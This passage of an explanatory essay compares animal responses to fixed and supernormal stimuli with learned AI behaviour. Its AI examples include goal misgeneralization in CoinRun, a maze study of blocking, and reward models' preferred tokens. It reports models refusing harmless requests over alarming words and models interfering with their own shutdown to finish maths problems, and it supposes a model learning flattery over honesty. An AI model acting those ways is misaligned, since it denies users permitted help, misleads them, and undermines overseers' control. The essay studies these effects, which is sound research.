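The researchers offered females a paralysed caterpillar at the entrance. Before an inspection, 22 of 25 refused it, but after one, often less than a minute later, 21 of 25 took it. The caterpillar alone therefore doesn't trigger food storing.

Oi and colleagues conclude that the wasp's decision depends on what she learned inside the burrow, but their result also fits a fixed chain in which each step makes the next one possible. Wasps that were just starting to dig a burrow all refused the caterpillar, but 30 out of 33 accepted one once the burrow was finished, even though there was no larva to assess.

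Baerends had already done an experiment that distinguishes between these explanations. According to Keijzer, he used plaster nests so that he could change the number of caterpillars inside. How much food the wasps brought depended on what they had found, and the effect of one inspection lasted through that day and even the next. A chain in which the visit only triggers the next step can't explain this. The order of the wasp's actions may be nearly fixed, but the amount of food depends on what she remembers about that nest.

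### How variable a "fixed" action pattern is

The ethologist George Barlow proposed the term "modal action pattern" in 1968 to replace "fixed action pattern". (A mode is the most common value in a set of measurements.) In a chapter of *How Animals Communicate* (1977), he argued that "fixed" implied more uniformity than researchers usually found. He also objected that the old term implied a theory about what causes the behaviour.

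Barlow compared patterns by their coefficient of variation, which is

CV = 100 × standard deviation / mean

Suppose a duck's courtship display lasts 1 second on average, with a standard deviation of 0.15 seconds. Its coefficient of variation is 15 per cent, but the differences are too small for an observer to see. A bout of preening that lasts 60 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 9 seconds, has the same coefficient of variation but looks much more variable. Barlow thought this explained why people had treated the 1959 film measurements of ducks as proof that their displays were fixed.

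Across the studies one researcher collected, the coefficient of variation for duration was usually between about 15 and 35 per cent, and rarely below 1.5 per cent. These figures may understate how much behaviour varies, since researchers tend to study the most regular patterns. But most of the figures also combined several animals, which makes each animal look less consistent than it is. In one lizard population, an estimated 98 per cent of the variation was between individuals. A routine can therefore vary a good deal across a species while each animal performs its own version almost identically each time. In another lizard, the final bob of a push-up display was too regular in each individual for film at 24 frames a second to show any variation.

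Barlow also separated several claims that Lorenz had combined. For example, a pattern might look the same every time without being inherited, or vary in form yet run to completion without outside feedback.

### Cues that don't always work

Tinbergen's sticklebacks, which attacked crude models with red bellies, are the standard example of animals responding to a fixed cue, but later results are less consistent. *Three-spined sticklebacks recognize familiar individuals by facial recognition* notes that textbooks still present the red belly as a typical sign stimulus, although several research groups have objected that red doesn't always provoke an attack and that males also attack without it. *Carotenoids‐based reddish pelvic spines in nonreproducing female and male sticklebacks*, which also used dummies, cites work by Rowland and Sevenster and by Wootton on how much individuals and populations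 differ in their responses to dummies.

These results mean that red is better described as one influence on whether a stickleback attacks than as an automatic trigger, though they don't overturn Tinbergen's observations of his own fish. Sticklebacks can also recognize familiar neighbours by their faces, so they know more about each other than the dummy experiments suggest.

Even a cue that works reliably may set off flexible behaviour. In *Induced parental care in a poison frog*, foster tadpoles on a frog's back were enough to make it set out for a pool, inspect it, leave the tadpoles there and go home. The sequence is stereotyped, but the frog relies on its long-term memory of where the pools are, so its route depends on what it has learned about its surroundings.

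Beavers are also said to respond to a fixed cue. According to a footnote in one of the online essays for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they plug holes when they hear running water but completely ignore visible leaks that people have made silent. The footnote cites no study, so readers can't check how many beavers the researchers tested, how long they waited or whether the water level fell. A beaver that ignored a silent leak for one night might still repair it once its pond began to drain. Sound is plausibly the main cue, but the claim that beavers completely ignore silent leaks needs better evidence. Even if the claim is true, it doesn't show whether their building movements are fixed.

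### Running past the coin

Trained agents can also move flexibly while following the wrong cue. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents often ran past it to the end, still jumping over obstacles and avoiding enemies.

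This failure is called goal misgeneralization, which means that an agent in a new situation competently pursues something other than what its designers intended. The agent kept heading for the end of the level, but its movements weren't rigid. A program generated the levels, so the agent couldn't succeed by repeating a memorized series of jumps.

It is less clear whether the agents had the goal of reaching the end or just a strong tendency to move right. Either would have led them to the coin on every training level and past it when it was moved. The agents failed less often when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels. This supports Pope's advice to train an AI on the situations in which it goes wrong.

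### Predicting what an agent will pursue

CoinRun shows that an agent can learn the wrong goal, but not how to predict which goal it will learn. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training history. They used small mazes so they could train many agents and change one thing at a time.

Each maze was an eight-by-eight grid, and each square had a 20 per cent chance of being a wall. The agent saw a picture of the whole maze and could move up, down, left or right. It received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal object and lost 0.1 for every other move. The attempt ended after 200 moves if the agent hadn't reached the goal. Every attempt used a new maze. The goal was one of twelve possible objects: a cross, plus, diamond or ring in black, red or blue.

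Brown and Young first trained one agent on each object for 3 million moves. They then made copies of each agent and trained every copy for another 3 million moves on one of the eight red or black objects. They left the blue objects out of this stage because the network handles red and blue the same way. This gave them 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two, or 108 in all.

Each test put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. The tests added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, so there were 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent faced each pair in 100 mazes.

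These agents had never had to choose between two objects, so they might have wandered about or chosen inconsistently. Instead, most of their choices fitted a ranking. Brown and Young gave each object an Elo score, the kind of rating used for chess players. If an agent's scores for objects A and B are V_A and V_B, the probability that it chooses A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

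A lead of 100 points gives A a 64 per cent chance, and a lead of 400 points gives it 91 per cent. The researchers worked out the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would reach more often in the rest. Excluding near-ties, 89.7 per cent of these predictions were correct. That figure is an average over a larger set of about 298 agents, many of which had trained with a second object in the maze that gave no reward.

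An agent could rank objects consistently because it wants certain objects or because certain visual features attract it. The scores look much like what the second would produce. Scoring each object by adding a value for its colour to a value for its shape gives about 88 per cent of the improvement over random guessing that comes from giving every object its own score. This resembles Tinbergen's finding that an animal's response usually grows stronger as a stimulus contains more of the relevant features.

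### Shape, colour and earlier goals

On average, shape influenced the agents more than colour did. After training, crosses attracted them most, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, attracted them least. But the effect depended on the goal's combination of shape and colour. An agent trained to reach a red cross went for crosses more than for red things, while one trained to reach a red diamond went for red things much more than for diamonds.

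Brown and Young attribute the general preference for shape to the convolutional network they used, a common type for processing images. That can't be the whole explanation, because Langosco and colleagues also used a convolutional network, and their maze agent, trained to reach a yellow line, generally chose a yellow gem over a red line. A developer who knew only that an agent used such a network could not safely predict which feature it would follow.

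Goals from the first stage of training often survived the second. An agent that had learned to reach blue diamonds and then red crosses still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds to most other objects. These preferences persisted because the second stage never contained a blue object or a diamond, so the agent never lost reward by going to one.

Earlier goals could also prevent new ones from forming. An agent trained to reach red diamonds and then red crosses developed a much weaker preference for crosses than an agent trained only on red crosses, while its preference for red grew stronger. It could already find a red cross by going to whatever was red, so it had little reason to learn the new shape. In some runs of this kind, the agent's score didn't drop when the goal changed.

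### Why an old cue blocks a new one

Psychologists call this effect blocking, and the usual explanation is a rule that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972. It describes how an animal learns which cues predict food or some other outcome:

ΔV_i = α_i · β · (λ − ΣV)

V_i is how strongly cue i predicts the outcome, and ΔV_i is how much that changes in one trial. ΣV is the total prediction from all the cues present, and λ is the total prediction that the outcome would justify. α_i depends on how noticeable cue i is, and β depends on the outcome. V_i doesn't change in trials where cue i is absent.

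Suppose a rat hears a tone before every meal until V for the tone reaches 1, the value of λ. An experimenter then turns on a light together with the tone. Food still follows, but the tone already predicts it completely, so λ − ΣV is zero and the rat learns nothing about the light. If the rat had met the tone and the light together from the start, and they were equally noticeable, V would have reached 0.5 for each.

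The same arithmetic works for an agent that trains on red diamonds and then on red crosses. Let λ be 1 and let α · β be 0.2 for every feature.

| Training so far | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trial with a red diamond | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Two trials with a red diamond | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Many trials with a red diamond | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Then many trials with a red cross | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
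| Only red crosses, from the start | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

When the red crosses first appear, red already supplies half of the prediction. Red and the cross split the remaining half equally, so the cross ends up with half the value it would have had without the earlier training, and red ends up with more. The diamond keeps its value because it no longer appears. Reversing the two stages would leave the cross with 0.5 and the diamond with 0.25, so the order matters when the goals share a feature.

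Brown and Young built their own model on a similar idea. It simulates how training changes ten numbers instead of the 4.8 million weights in the real network. If all features are independent and equally noticeable, and the initial values are zero, the model divides the learning in the same proportions as the table. Brown and Young then adjusted the model to fit their agents by allowing some features to be learned faster than others and learning about one feature to affect learning about another.

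In the fitted model, crosses are about twice as easy to learn about as red, and diamonds are somewhat harder than red. Without prior learning, training on a red cross gives about two thirds of the value to the cross, and training on a red diamond gives slightly more than half to red. This explains the odd result that one agent mainly followed shape and the other mainly followed colour.

The model predicted which object an agent would prefer in 79 to 88 per cent of clear cases, depending on how the researchers treated attempts in which the agent reached neither object. It did almost as well on agents they had left out when fitting it. A version that used only the last stage of training managed 72 to 77 per cent, so the earlier training mattered. But a version that included both goals and ignored their order did nearly as well as the full model. Order can matter a lot for a particular agent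 even if it makes little difference on average.

Brown and Young trained each agent only once, with one training method and one kind of network, so chance may explain some of the individual cases. They hope that similar methods will help to predict the values of language models, which also go through several stages of training. If blocking occurs in language models, a model that has already learned to please its users might learn little honesty from conversations in which honest answers also please them. To teach it the difference, developers would need conversations in which honesty and pleasing the user require different answers. The experiments with coloured shapes in a maze don't show how strong this effect would be in language models.

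### Refusing because of a word

Some language models refuse harmless requests because they contain an alarming word. A programmer who asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program, might get a refusal. In 2023 Paul Röttger and colleagues created a test called XSTest to measure such mistakes. It contains 250 harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, and 200 requests that most models should refuse. The harmless requests work somewhat like a dummy experiment, because they keep the suspicious wording but change the meaning. Llama 2, a model from Meta, refused more than a third of them outright.

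That model is old, and such refusals now seem to be much rarer in ordinary use. Even the more cautious model in OpenAI's 2026 experiment with good traits refused fewer than 3 per cent of everyday requests for any reason, and alarming words can have caused only some of those refusals. But few everyday requests mention killing anything, so this figure is weak evidence about requests chosen to be misleading.

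A word like "kill" is a good proxy for harm if most of the training requests that contain it are harmful. A model gains little by learning the rare exceptions, as with the lamp over the maze exit. Blocking could make this worse, because once the word predicts that a refusal will earn reward, the model has less to gain from learning about the rest of the sentence. Developers can weaken the cue by adding many harmless requests that contain the same words, much as Langosco and colleagues moved the coin.

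### Fixed movements, fixed cues and fixed aims

The kind of rigidity an agent acquires depends largely on what stayed the same while it was learning. An agent trained in a single unchanging maze could earn the full reward by memorizing a series of moves, but it would then walk into walls in any other maze. The memorized series would be a fixed movement, like the goose's neck pull. Brown and Young prevented this by changing the maze every time, but they kept the goal the same within each stage, so their agents could still rely on a fixed colour or shape.

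The maze agents' network chooses each move from the current picture alone, producing a probability for each of the four moves, and has no memory of earlier pictures. If someone kept moving a red cross away just before the agent arrived, the agent would pursue it with the same probabilities the fortieth time as the first. It could adapt its route, but it couldn't detect that it kept failing. "Sphexish" describes this agent better than it describes Sphex, since many of the wasps eventually did something else.

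Language models aren't limited in this way, because their input can include what has already happened in a conversation or task. A model that has tried the same repair five times can use the record of those failures to try a different repair. It may still respond to a fixed cue, such as an alarming word, but a user can give it something else to respond to by explaining what the word means.

That flexibility makes a fixed aim more troublesome, because an agent that can detect a failed attempt can also look for another way to achieve the same aim, including one its developers never considered. The models that interfered with their own shutdown to finish their maths problems were flexible in this sense, but their aim wasn't entirely fixed, since clearer instructions made some of them comply.

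## Why animals prefer exaggerated stimuli

An animal that relies on a fixed cue will sometimes respond to the wrong object because it shares that cue. This explains why a bird might sit on a wooden egg, but not why it would choose a giant wooden egg over its own. To explain that preference, researchers have looked at how animals learn to tell stimuli apart and at which stimuli their ancestors never encountered.

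### Gull chicks and a banded rod

An adult herring gull has a yellow bill with a red spot near the tip. Newly hatched chicks peck at the bill, and the parent responds by regurgitating food. In tests published in 1950, Tinbergen and A. C. Perdeck showed chicks a series of slightly different model heads. The chicks pecked more at a head with a long, thin bill than at a normal one. They pecked most at a thin red rod with three white rings near its pointed tip, though it hardly resembled a gull.

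Tinbergen's later accounts of his gull experiments are an unreliable guide to what he found. Carel ten Cate (2009) compared them with the original data and documented how Tinbergen changed the story over the years, possibly because he expected a particular result. John Whitfield's 2009 report for *Nature* likened the study to an anecdote that grew "slightly more legendary" with each telling. Ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues repeated and extended the tests of the red spot in *Tinbergen revisited* (2009). Such tests are hard to run fairly because chicks lose interest in a model they have seen several times, so a model shown more often than the others will seem less attractive than it is.

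These doubts concern the spot. The best evidence about the rod comes from another species. In *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, Ross-Smith (2009) notes that Tinbergen and Perdeck did not test the rod's advantage statistically. On the island of Flat Holm, she tested 31 incubator-hatched chicks, about a day old. She showed each chick a banded rod, a card model of an adult's head in profile and a card model of the head from below, in random order. In 30 seconds, the chicks pecked the rod 21.7 times on average, the profile 17.1 times and the view from below 16.2 times.

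The rod drew 27 per cent more pecks than the model of the head in profile. Tinbergen and Perdeck explained the rod's appeal by proposing that a chick crouching in the nest first sees its parent's bill from below, where the bill looks narrow and the red spot looks long, and that the rod exaggerates this view. If so, the model of the head from below should have drawn more pecks than the profile, but it drew slightly fewer.

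### What makes the rod attractive

Ross-Smith then added the rod's features to the card head one at a time and tested 22 more chicks.

| Model | Pecks in 30 seconds | Gain over the plain head |
|---|---|---|
| Plain head | 10.4 | – |
| Head with a thin bill | 10.5 | 0.1 |
| Head with a long bill | 11.0 | 0.6 |
| Head with a red bill and yellow spot | 13.9 | 3.5 |
| Head with three white stripes on the bill | 17.1 | 6.7 |
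| Banded rod | 20.9 | 10.5 |

The four separate gains add up to 10.9, almost the same as the rod's advantage. Ethologists call this heterogeneous summation, in which an animal's responses to separate features add together. An artificial object can therefore draw a stronger response than the natural one by combining features that never occur together in nature.

The stripes made the biggest difference, yet no gull in this group has white stripes on its bill, so the rod is more than an exaggerated bill. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought the stripes added contrast. Ross-Smith suspects that the chicks take the rod for food, since their parents feed them reddish, segmented worms in their first days. Earlier researchers had also noticed that chicks peep at model heads but are fairly quiet while they peck at rods. Ross-Smith couldn't rule out the simpler possibility that stripes happen to excite a chick's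 visual system.

In Ross-Smith's next experiment, the supernormal effect almost disappeared. She gave 22 chicks the plain head, the rod, and four heads that each had three of the rod's four features. The plain head drew 20.1 pecks and the rod 22.0, a difference that could easily be chance. The same plain head had drawn only about half as many pecks before. She suggests that seeing so many attractive models made the chicks peck more at everything. The size of a supernormal effect therefore depends on what else the experimenter shows.

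Exaggeration also had limits. When Ross-Smith varied the rod's thickness, chicks pecked most at rods 3 to 4.5 millimetres thick and less at thinner or thicker ones.

### How experience changes the peck

Some gull chicks don't prefer the long, thin bill. In *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks at Models of the Parental Head*, Hailman (1962) showed cardboard heads with different bills to nine laughing gull chicks in North Carolina, for a minute each. The normal bill drew an average of 26.8 pecks, the long, thin one 20.7 and a very short one 10.0. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant, but was in the opposite direction to Tinbergen and Perdeck's result. Hailman reports that black-headed gull chicks also peck a long, thin bill no more often than a normal one.

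Hailman's chicks ranged from still-wet hatchlings to chicks growing flight feathers, so many had already fed from real parents. In *How an Instinct is Learned* (1969), he concluded that the instinct is not fully developed at birth and that its normal development depends strongly on the chick's experience. Ross-Smith found signs of this in parent-reared chicks. Heavier chicks, which were probably older, tended to respond less to flat models and more to realistic ones.

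Her incubator chicks, by contrast, increased their pecking at the rod faster than their pecking at the heads over their first two days. These chicks had no parents to learn from, which suggests that chicks need contact with real gulls, and not just time, to sharpen the response. A preference for an exaggerated stimulus can therefore grow while an animal is learning, if what it learns doesn't include the natural stimulus.

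### Giant eggs and beer bottles

Tinbergen's best-known egg example is the oystercatcher, a wading bird that will try to sit on a giant model egg instead of its own. Ross-Smith lists herring gulls, greylag geese and pied flycatchers among other birds that respond supernormally to eggs of particular sizes or colours. *Fluorescent proteins function as a prey attractant*, a study of jellyfish lures, reports that birds in the classic experiments would even choose a gigantic cube. This seems to conflict with Tinbergen's statement that gulls will incubate almost anything as long as it is rounded. Both could be true if the effects of different features add together, because enough extra size could then make up for the wrong shape.

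A preference for larger eggs may be useful within the natural range of sizes. Ross-Smith cites research showing that gull chicks from larger eggs are in better condition than chicks from smaller ones. A bird that favoured the largest egg available would then lose nothing unless an experimenter gave it an oversized model egg.

The example people retell most often happened without an experimenter. In September 1981, the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz saw male jewel beetles trying to mate with discarded beer bottles in Dongara, Western Australia, according to Australian Geographic's *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle*. Males of this species fly a metre or two above the ground in search of the large, flightless females.

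Gwynne and Rentz then set out four bottles on open ground. KUNC's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013) quotes their report that two of the bottles attracted beetles within 30 minutes, and that six males mounted bottles and stayed until the researchers removed them. One male stayed on while ants bit his genitals. WGBH (2013) adds that the bottles had long been dry and that the males didn't gather at the open end, so beer wasn't the attraction. In *Beetles on the Bottle* (1983), Gwynne and Rentz suggested that the males were responding to the colour of the glass and the light reflecting from small bumps on it.

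This observation of six beetles shows that a male could fail to notice his mistake for as long as the researchers watched, even when staying was plainly harming him. It doesn't show that the beetles preferred bottles to females, because nobody offered them a choice between the two. Nor did anyone vary the colour and the bumps separately, as Ross-Smith did with the features of the rod.

### How learning to avoid one stimulus shifts a preference

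Training can give animals a preference for exaggerated stimuli that they did not have before. In 1959 H. M. Hanson rewarded pigeons for pecking at a disc lit with greenish light of 550 nanometres, and gave some of them no reward when the light was 555 nanometres. He then tested the pigeons with a range of colours. Those that had learned to ignore 555 nanometres pecked most at about 540, a colour for which they had never been rewarded. When the strongest response shifts past the rewarded stimulus, away from the unrewarded one, it is called peak shift.

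*Making Decisions under Ambiguity* outlines the usual explanation, which involves two generalization gradients. A generalization gradient is a curve showing how strongly an animal responds to stimuli that differ more and more from the one it was trained on. Reward produces a hill of excitation centred on the rewarded stimulus, and the lack of reward produces a hill of inhibition centred on the unrewarded one. The animal's response is the excitation minus the inhibition.

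Suppose the rewarded stimulus has the value 10 on some scale, and the unrewarded one has the value 8. If the inhibition is half as strong as the excitation, the response to a stimulus x could be

R(x) = exp(−(x − 10)²/8) − 0.5 · exp(−(x − 8)²/8)

| Stimulus | Excitation | Inhibition | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.607 | 0.500 | 0.107 |
| 9 | 0.882 | 0.441 | 0.441 |
| 10 (rewarded) | 1.000 | 0.303 | 0.697 |
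| 10.6 | 0.956 | 0.215 | 0.741 |
| 11 | 0.882 | 0.162 | 0.720 |
| 12 | 0.607 | 0.068 | 0.539 |

The response is about 0.70 at the rewarded value of 10 but peaks at about 0.74 near 10.6. The excitation curve is almost flat at its top, so excitation barely drops slightly above 10. Inhibition is still falling steeply there, so the animal's response rises until excitation falls as fast as inhibition. If the unrewarded stimulus had been at 2 instead of 8, there would have been almost no inhibition near 10 and so almost no shift. Peak shift therefore occurs when the two stimuli are hard to tell apart.

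The shift in this example is small, and the strongest response is only 6 per cent above the response to the rewarded stimulus. Some experiments find an even smaller difference. In *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves* (2023), bumblebees visited a stimulus just beyond the rewarded one about as often as the rewarded one itself. The subtraction is also too simple, because animals often respond more vigorously after this kind of training than before it, and subtracting inhibition can't explain an increase. But it correctly predicts the direction of the shift, and it shows that an animal can prefer something it has never met without having an instinct for it.

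### Why some preferences keep growing

A shift of this kind is bounded. In the worked example, the response falls to 0.13 at 14, so an extreme stimulus would draw only a weak response. If size worked the same way as colour, this kind of shift could not produce a preference for anything like the giant egg.

Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003), in *A century of generalization*, reviewed experiments from ethology and psychology and found two common shapes of gradient. When a change rearranges a fixed amount of stimulation on the sense organs, such as a light changing colour but not brightness, responses peak close to the familiar stimulus and are not much stronger there than to the familiar stimulus itself. When a change increases the amount of stimulation, such as a light getting brighter or a sound getting louder, responses often keep rising, and some unfamiliar stimuli draw much stronger responses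 than familiar ones.

The difference makes sense given what the sense organs send to the brain. Different cells in the eye respond best to different colours, so a change of colour moves activity from cells the animal has learned about to cells it hasn't. A brighter light instead makes the same cells fire faster. Suppose an animal has a single light-sensitive cell, whose firing rate equals the brightness of the light. The animal learns to respond with strength 0 to a brightness of 1 and with strength 1 to a brightness of 2. The simplest rule that fits both responses is to subtract 1 from the firing rate. At a brightness of 4, that rule gives a response of 3, three times the response to the rewarded light.

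Real cells can fire only so fast, so the response must eventually level off. But similarity alone can't explain why it rises, because it predicts a weaker response to a brightness of 4 than to the rewarded light itself. *Intensity generalisation* makes this objection to similarity-based theories and argues that models must represent the sense organs realistically to reproduce the data.

Animals often respond to size as they do to brightness, because a larger object usually covers more of the retina. Endler and Basolo (1998) mention open-ended preferences for greater size, volume and brightness, and expect these preferences to keep changing what animals find attractive in a mate. But size can also have an optimum, as the thickness of Ross-Smith's rods did.

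Ethologists have usually reserved "supernormal stimulus" for inherited responses, while psychologists have used "peak shift" for learned ones. Ghirlanda and Enquist found no difference in principle between the two. They report largely the same patterns in insects, fish, birds and mammals, for both inherited and learned responses. Their conclusion weakens Tinbergen's reason for keeping sign stimuli separate from conditioned reactions, at least for exaggerated stimuli.

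### Stimuli that selection never tested

Natural selection shapes inherited responses much as an experimenter shapes learned ones by giving or withholding food. J. E. R. Staddon argued in *A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli* (1975) that selection can't act against a response to a stimulus that never occurs. A wild oystercatcher that ignored small eggs would lose chicks, but a tendency to abandon its clutch for an egg the size of a football would do no harm, because there were no such eggs. Selection therefore set a lower limit on the size of egg the bird would accept, but no upper limit.

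If selection never acted on responses to giant eggs, nothing would have prevented birds from preferring them, but birds might just as well have feared or ignored them. The generalization gradient explains why birds prefer them. A bird that has to reject things that are too small will respond more strongly as size increases, and its response will keep rising beyond the largest real egg unless something has stopped it.

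Some female animals prefer traits that males of their own species lack. Ross-Smith describes how female least auklets, small seabirds whose males have no crest, prefer males to which experimenters have attached crests like those of related species. Females of one South American frog species prefer calls that end with an extra sound, which their own males don't make. A similar mismatch occurs in chicks. *The Pecking Response of Young Arctic Terns Sterna macrura* (1964) reports that tern chicks pecked more at a bill with the black tip that adults have in winter than at a plain red bill, the colour their parents have in the breeding season.

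A preference may also have evolved for another purpose. In several species of fish, females prefer red males whether or not the males of their species are red, probably because red signals nutritious food. Ross-Smith's explanation of the striped rod is of this type. In such cases selection acted on the response in feeding rather than in begging or courtship, and Staddon's argument applies only to the situations where the response had never been harmful.

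### Exaggerated preferences in simulated networks

In a 1993 study described in Down To Earth's *Turning on the sexually fastidious female*, Magnus Enquist and Anthony Arak used small neural networks to test whether a preference for exaggerated stimuli could arise without any special instinct. Each network's input represented a male bird with a tail of a certain length, and the strength of its output represented a female's response. They trained the networks by mimicking natural selection, keeping those that best distinguished long-tailed males from short-tailed ones. The trained networks responded more strongly to some exaggerated tails absent from their training than to the long tails they were trained on.

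Enquist and Arak called these "hidden preferences" because they went unseen until a male appeared who satisfied them. If males can vary, those who go further in the preferred direction have an advantage, and tails can grow longer over the generations even if a female can learn nothing useful about a male from his long tail. This would explain some of the extravagant ornaments that had puzzled biologists since Darwin.

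Marian Stamp Dawkins and Tim Guilford replied in 1995 with *An exaggerated preference for simple neural network models of signal evolution?* They argued that such simple networks may differ from real animals' recognition systems in important ways, and so couldn't reveal general principles of perception. They also disputed that the networks' response to exaggerated signals closely paralleled peak shift or supernormal stimulation. Another critique, *Modelling biases and biasing models*, reran Enquist and Arak's later simulation of symmetrical displays with looser assumptions, and criticized the debate for paying little attention to the method.

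Dawkins and Guilford's objection is strong if the aim is to explain birds. A network of a few dozen units can show that a preference for exaggeration needs no special cause, but it can't show that birds acquired the preference this way. The objection matters less if the aim is to understand what networks do, because the network is then the object of study rather than a model of a bird. Much larger networks also respond to exaggeration. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026), an image optimized to excite a simulated face area excited it about four times as strongly as a photograph of a face did.

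### How animals escape

Biologists call a situation like the beetles' an evolutionary trap. According to *Ecological and evolutionary traps* (2002), a trap arises when people suddenly alter an environment and a cue that used to lead animals to a good outcome no longer does. The animals keep following the cue, so they survive or reproduce less well. *Ecological novelty and the emergence of evolutionary traps* (Robertson, Rehage and Sih, 2013) reviews such cases. National Geographic (2013) introduced the review with a photograph of a Cuban tree frog trying to eat a Christmas light.

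A false cue can trap some animals even if it is only as attractive as the real one. The frog, for example, may attack the light simply because it can't tell the light from prey. A more attractive cue, or supernormal stimulus, is worse because the animal will choose it even when the real thing is available.

An individual can sometimes learn to avoid a trap. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* (2019) points out that animals often respond to new situations in ways that worked in old ones, so they must usually make a mistake before they can learn from it. They can learn this way if the mistake is unpleasant, has quick effects and isn't fatal. A frog that survives swallowing something hot might leave lights alone afterwards. The beetle's mistake keeps him from meeting females, and he has no way to connect that loss to the bottle.

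If individual animals can't learn to avoid an exaggerated stimulus, a population can stop responding to it only through selection, which works faster when more animals encounter the stimulus. Suppose one male beetle in a hundred finds a bottle and spends his life trying to mate with it instead of with females, while a few males are born indifferent to bottles. The indifferent males will leave about 1 per cent more young than the others. If every son inherited his father's response to bottles, indifferent males would take about 460 generations to increase from 1 per cent of the population to half.

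Even that assumes indifference to bottles has no disadvantage. If indifferent males also overlooked 2 per cent of real females, they would leave fewer young than males that tried to mate with bottles, and the attraction to bottles would persist. Selection can avoid this only if some males can tell bottles from females by another feature, or reject anything much larger than a female while still responding to females. A change in the bottles may have rescued the beetles instead. Newer bottles are mostly darker and lack the bumps, which presumably makes them less attractive.

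A species may not evolve resistance to an exaggerated stimulus even after long exposure to it. Cuckoos lay their eggs in other birds' nests, and Ross-Smith describes their chicks' colourful mouths and intense begging calls as a natural example of a supernormal stimulus, although some researchers dispute this. A host that fed begging chicks less eagerly would also neglect its own young, and the cuckoo, unlike a bottle, can evolve in response to any defence.

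People can also avoid preferring exaggerated stimuli by thinking of the stimuli differently. *A step to the left and a jump to the right* (2019) reports that volunteers who learned to respond to lines at certain angles showed peak shift, but a separate group whom the researchers told to think of the lines as clock hands did not. The second group could presumably identify an angle as a particular time instead of judging whether it was far enough from the wrong angle. An animal or a machine that classifies stimuli by a richer description than the cue itself might avoid the preference in the same way, unless the exaggerated object also fits that description.

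### What the theory predicts for any learner

These explanations apply to any system, biological or not, that learns or evolves to respond to some stimuli and not others, and then meets a stimulus outside the range it was selected or trained on. It should respond most strongly to stimuli that differ from the unrewarded examples even more than the rewarded ones do. This shift in preference should be small when a change only rearranges the input, and can be large when a change adds more of a feature that already strengthens the response. If several features each strengthen the response separately, a combination that never occurs in nature may produce a stronger response than any natural example.

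The theory also predicts when animals will not prefer exaggerated stimuli. If the worked example had included unrewarded stimuli at both 8 and 12, and both had produced equal inhibition, the strongest response would have stayed at 10. A learner that has met examples that are too large as well as too small should therefore prefer something close to the real thing. This holds only for the features that varied in those examples. A bird that had learned to reject giant eggs could still prefer eggs with unnaturally bright colours.

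Peak shift predicts which of the available options a learner will choose, but not whether it will seek out a more extreme one. Turner argued that his trash-collecting robot would not seek one out. The animal examples do not show this kind of seeking, since the gull chicks pecked at whatever Ross-Smith held in front of them and the beetles came across bottles while looking for females.

The theory is hard to test on inherited preferences because nobody has a record of what an animal's ancestors had to accept and reject. If herring gull chicks prefer a long, thin bill and laughing gull chicks don't, a biologist can always explain the difference by supposing that their ancestors encountered different stimuli. Hanson avoided this problem by choosing the rewarded and unrewarded colours himself. Anyone who trains a neural network can also choose the training examples, and use them to predict the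 direction of an exaggerated preference before testing for it.

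## Exaggerated inputs that trained models prefer

The reward model that scores a language model's answers is an obvious place to look for exaggerated preferences in AI. It learns from people's choices between ordinary answers, but training pushes the language model towards whatever scores highest, even if it is unlike anything people compared. If the scores keep rising beyond the range of the examples, as a bird's response to size can, the language model will learn to exaggerate.

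### Scoring every one-word answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, tested ten open reward models on the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer, a more thorough test than anyone could run on a gull chick. The vocabularies, which include fragments of computer code, have about 256,000 tokens in models built on Google's Gemma 2 and about 128,000 in those built on Meta's Llama 3.

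A small Gemma-based model scored "LOVE" highest, followed closely by "felicity", "wonder" and "HOPE". Its lowest scores went mostly to slurs and words for violence. A Llama-based model from the same developer scored "freedom" highest, and most of its lowest scores went to bits of code.

Both models also gave very low scores to some ordinary words for minority groups. Christian and colleagues suspect that efforts to make models harmless caused these words to appear mostly in rejected answers in the training data. The words would then serve as cues for harm, much as "kill" does for language models that refuse harmless requests.

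The comparison with people used data from a website where 12,515 users had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. On average, a reward model and the website's users would rank about 64 per cent of pairs the same way, and two reward models about 78 per cent. (These figures are calculated from the average rank correlations, 0.29 and 0.55, and ignore ties.) Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one chose "Sports bra" and another the book "Gödel, Escher, Bach". The users' favourite was "Universe", which the models ranked 320th on average.

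The website's users aren't a representative sample, and they saw pictures as well as words, so some of their disagreement with the models may come from how the test was done. But that can't explain why the models disagreed with one another. An exaggerated answer that scores highly with one reward model may therefore not score highly with another.

Christian and colleagues also searched for longer answers with an algorithm that swaps tokens to raise the score. For the Gemma-based model, it found the answer "** LOVE **", which scored 9.0, compared with 4.6 for "LOVE" alone. The difference is about three times the standard deviation of single-token scores. Asterisks usually mark bold text, so formatting may add to the word's appeal, as white stripes added to the appeal of a model gull's bill. But the search changed several tokens at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

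### Biases in ordinary answers

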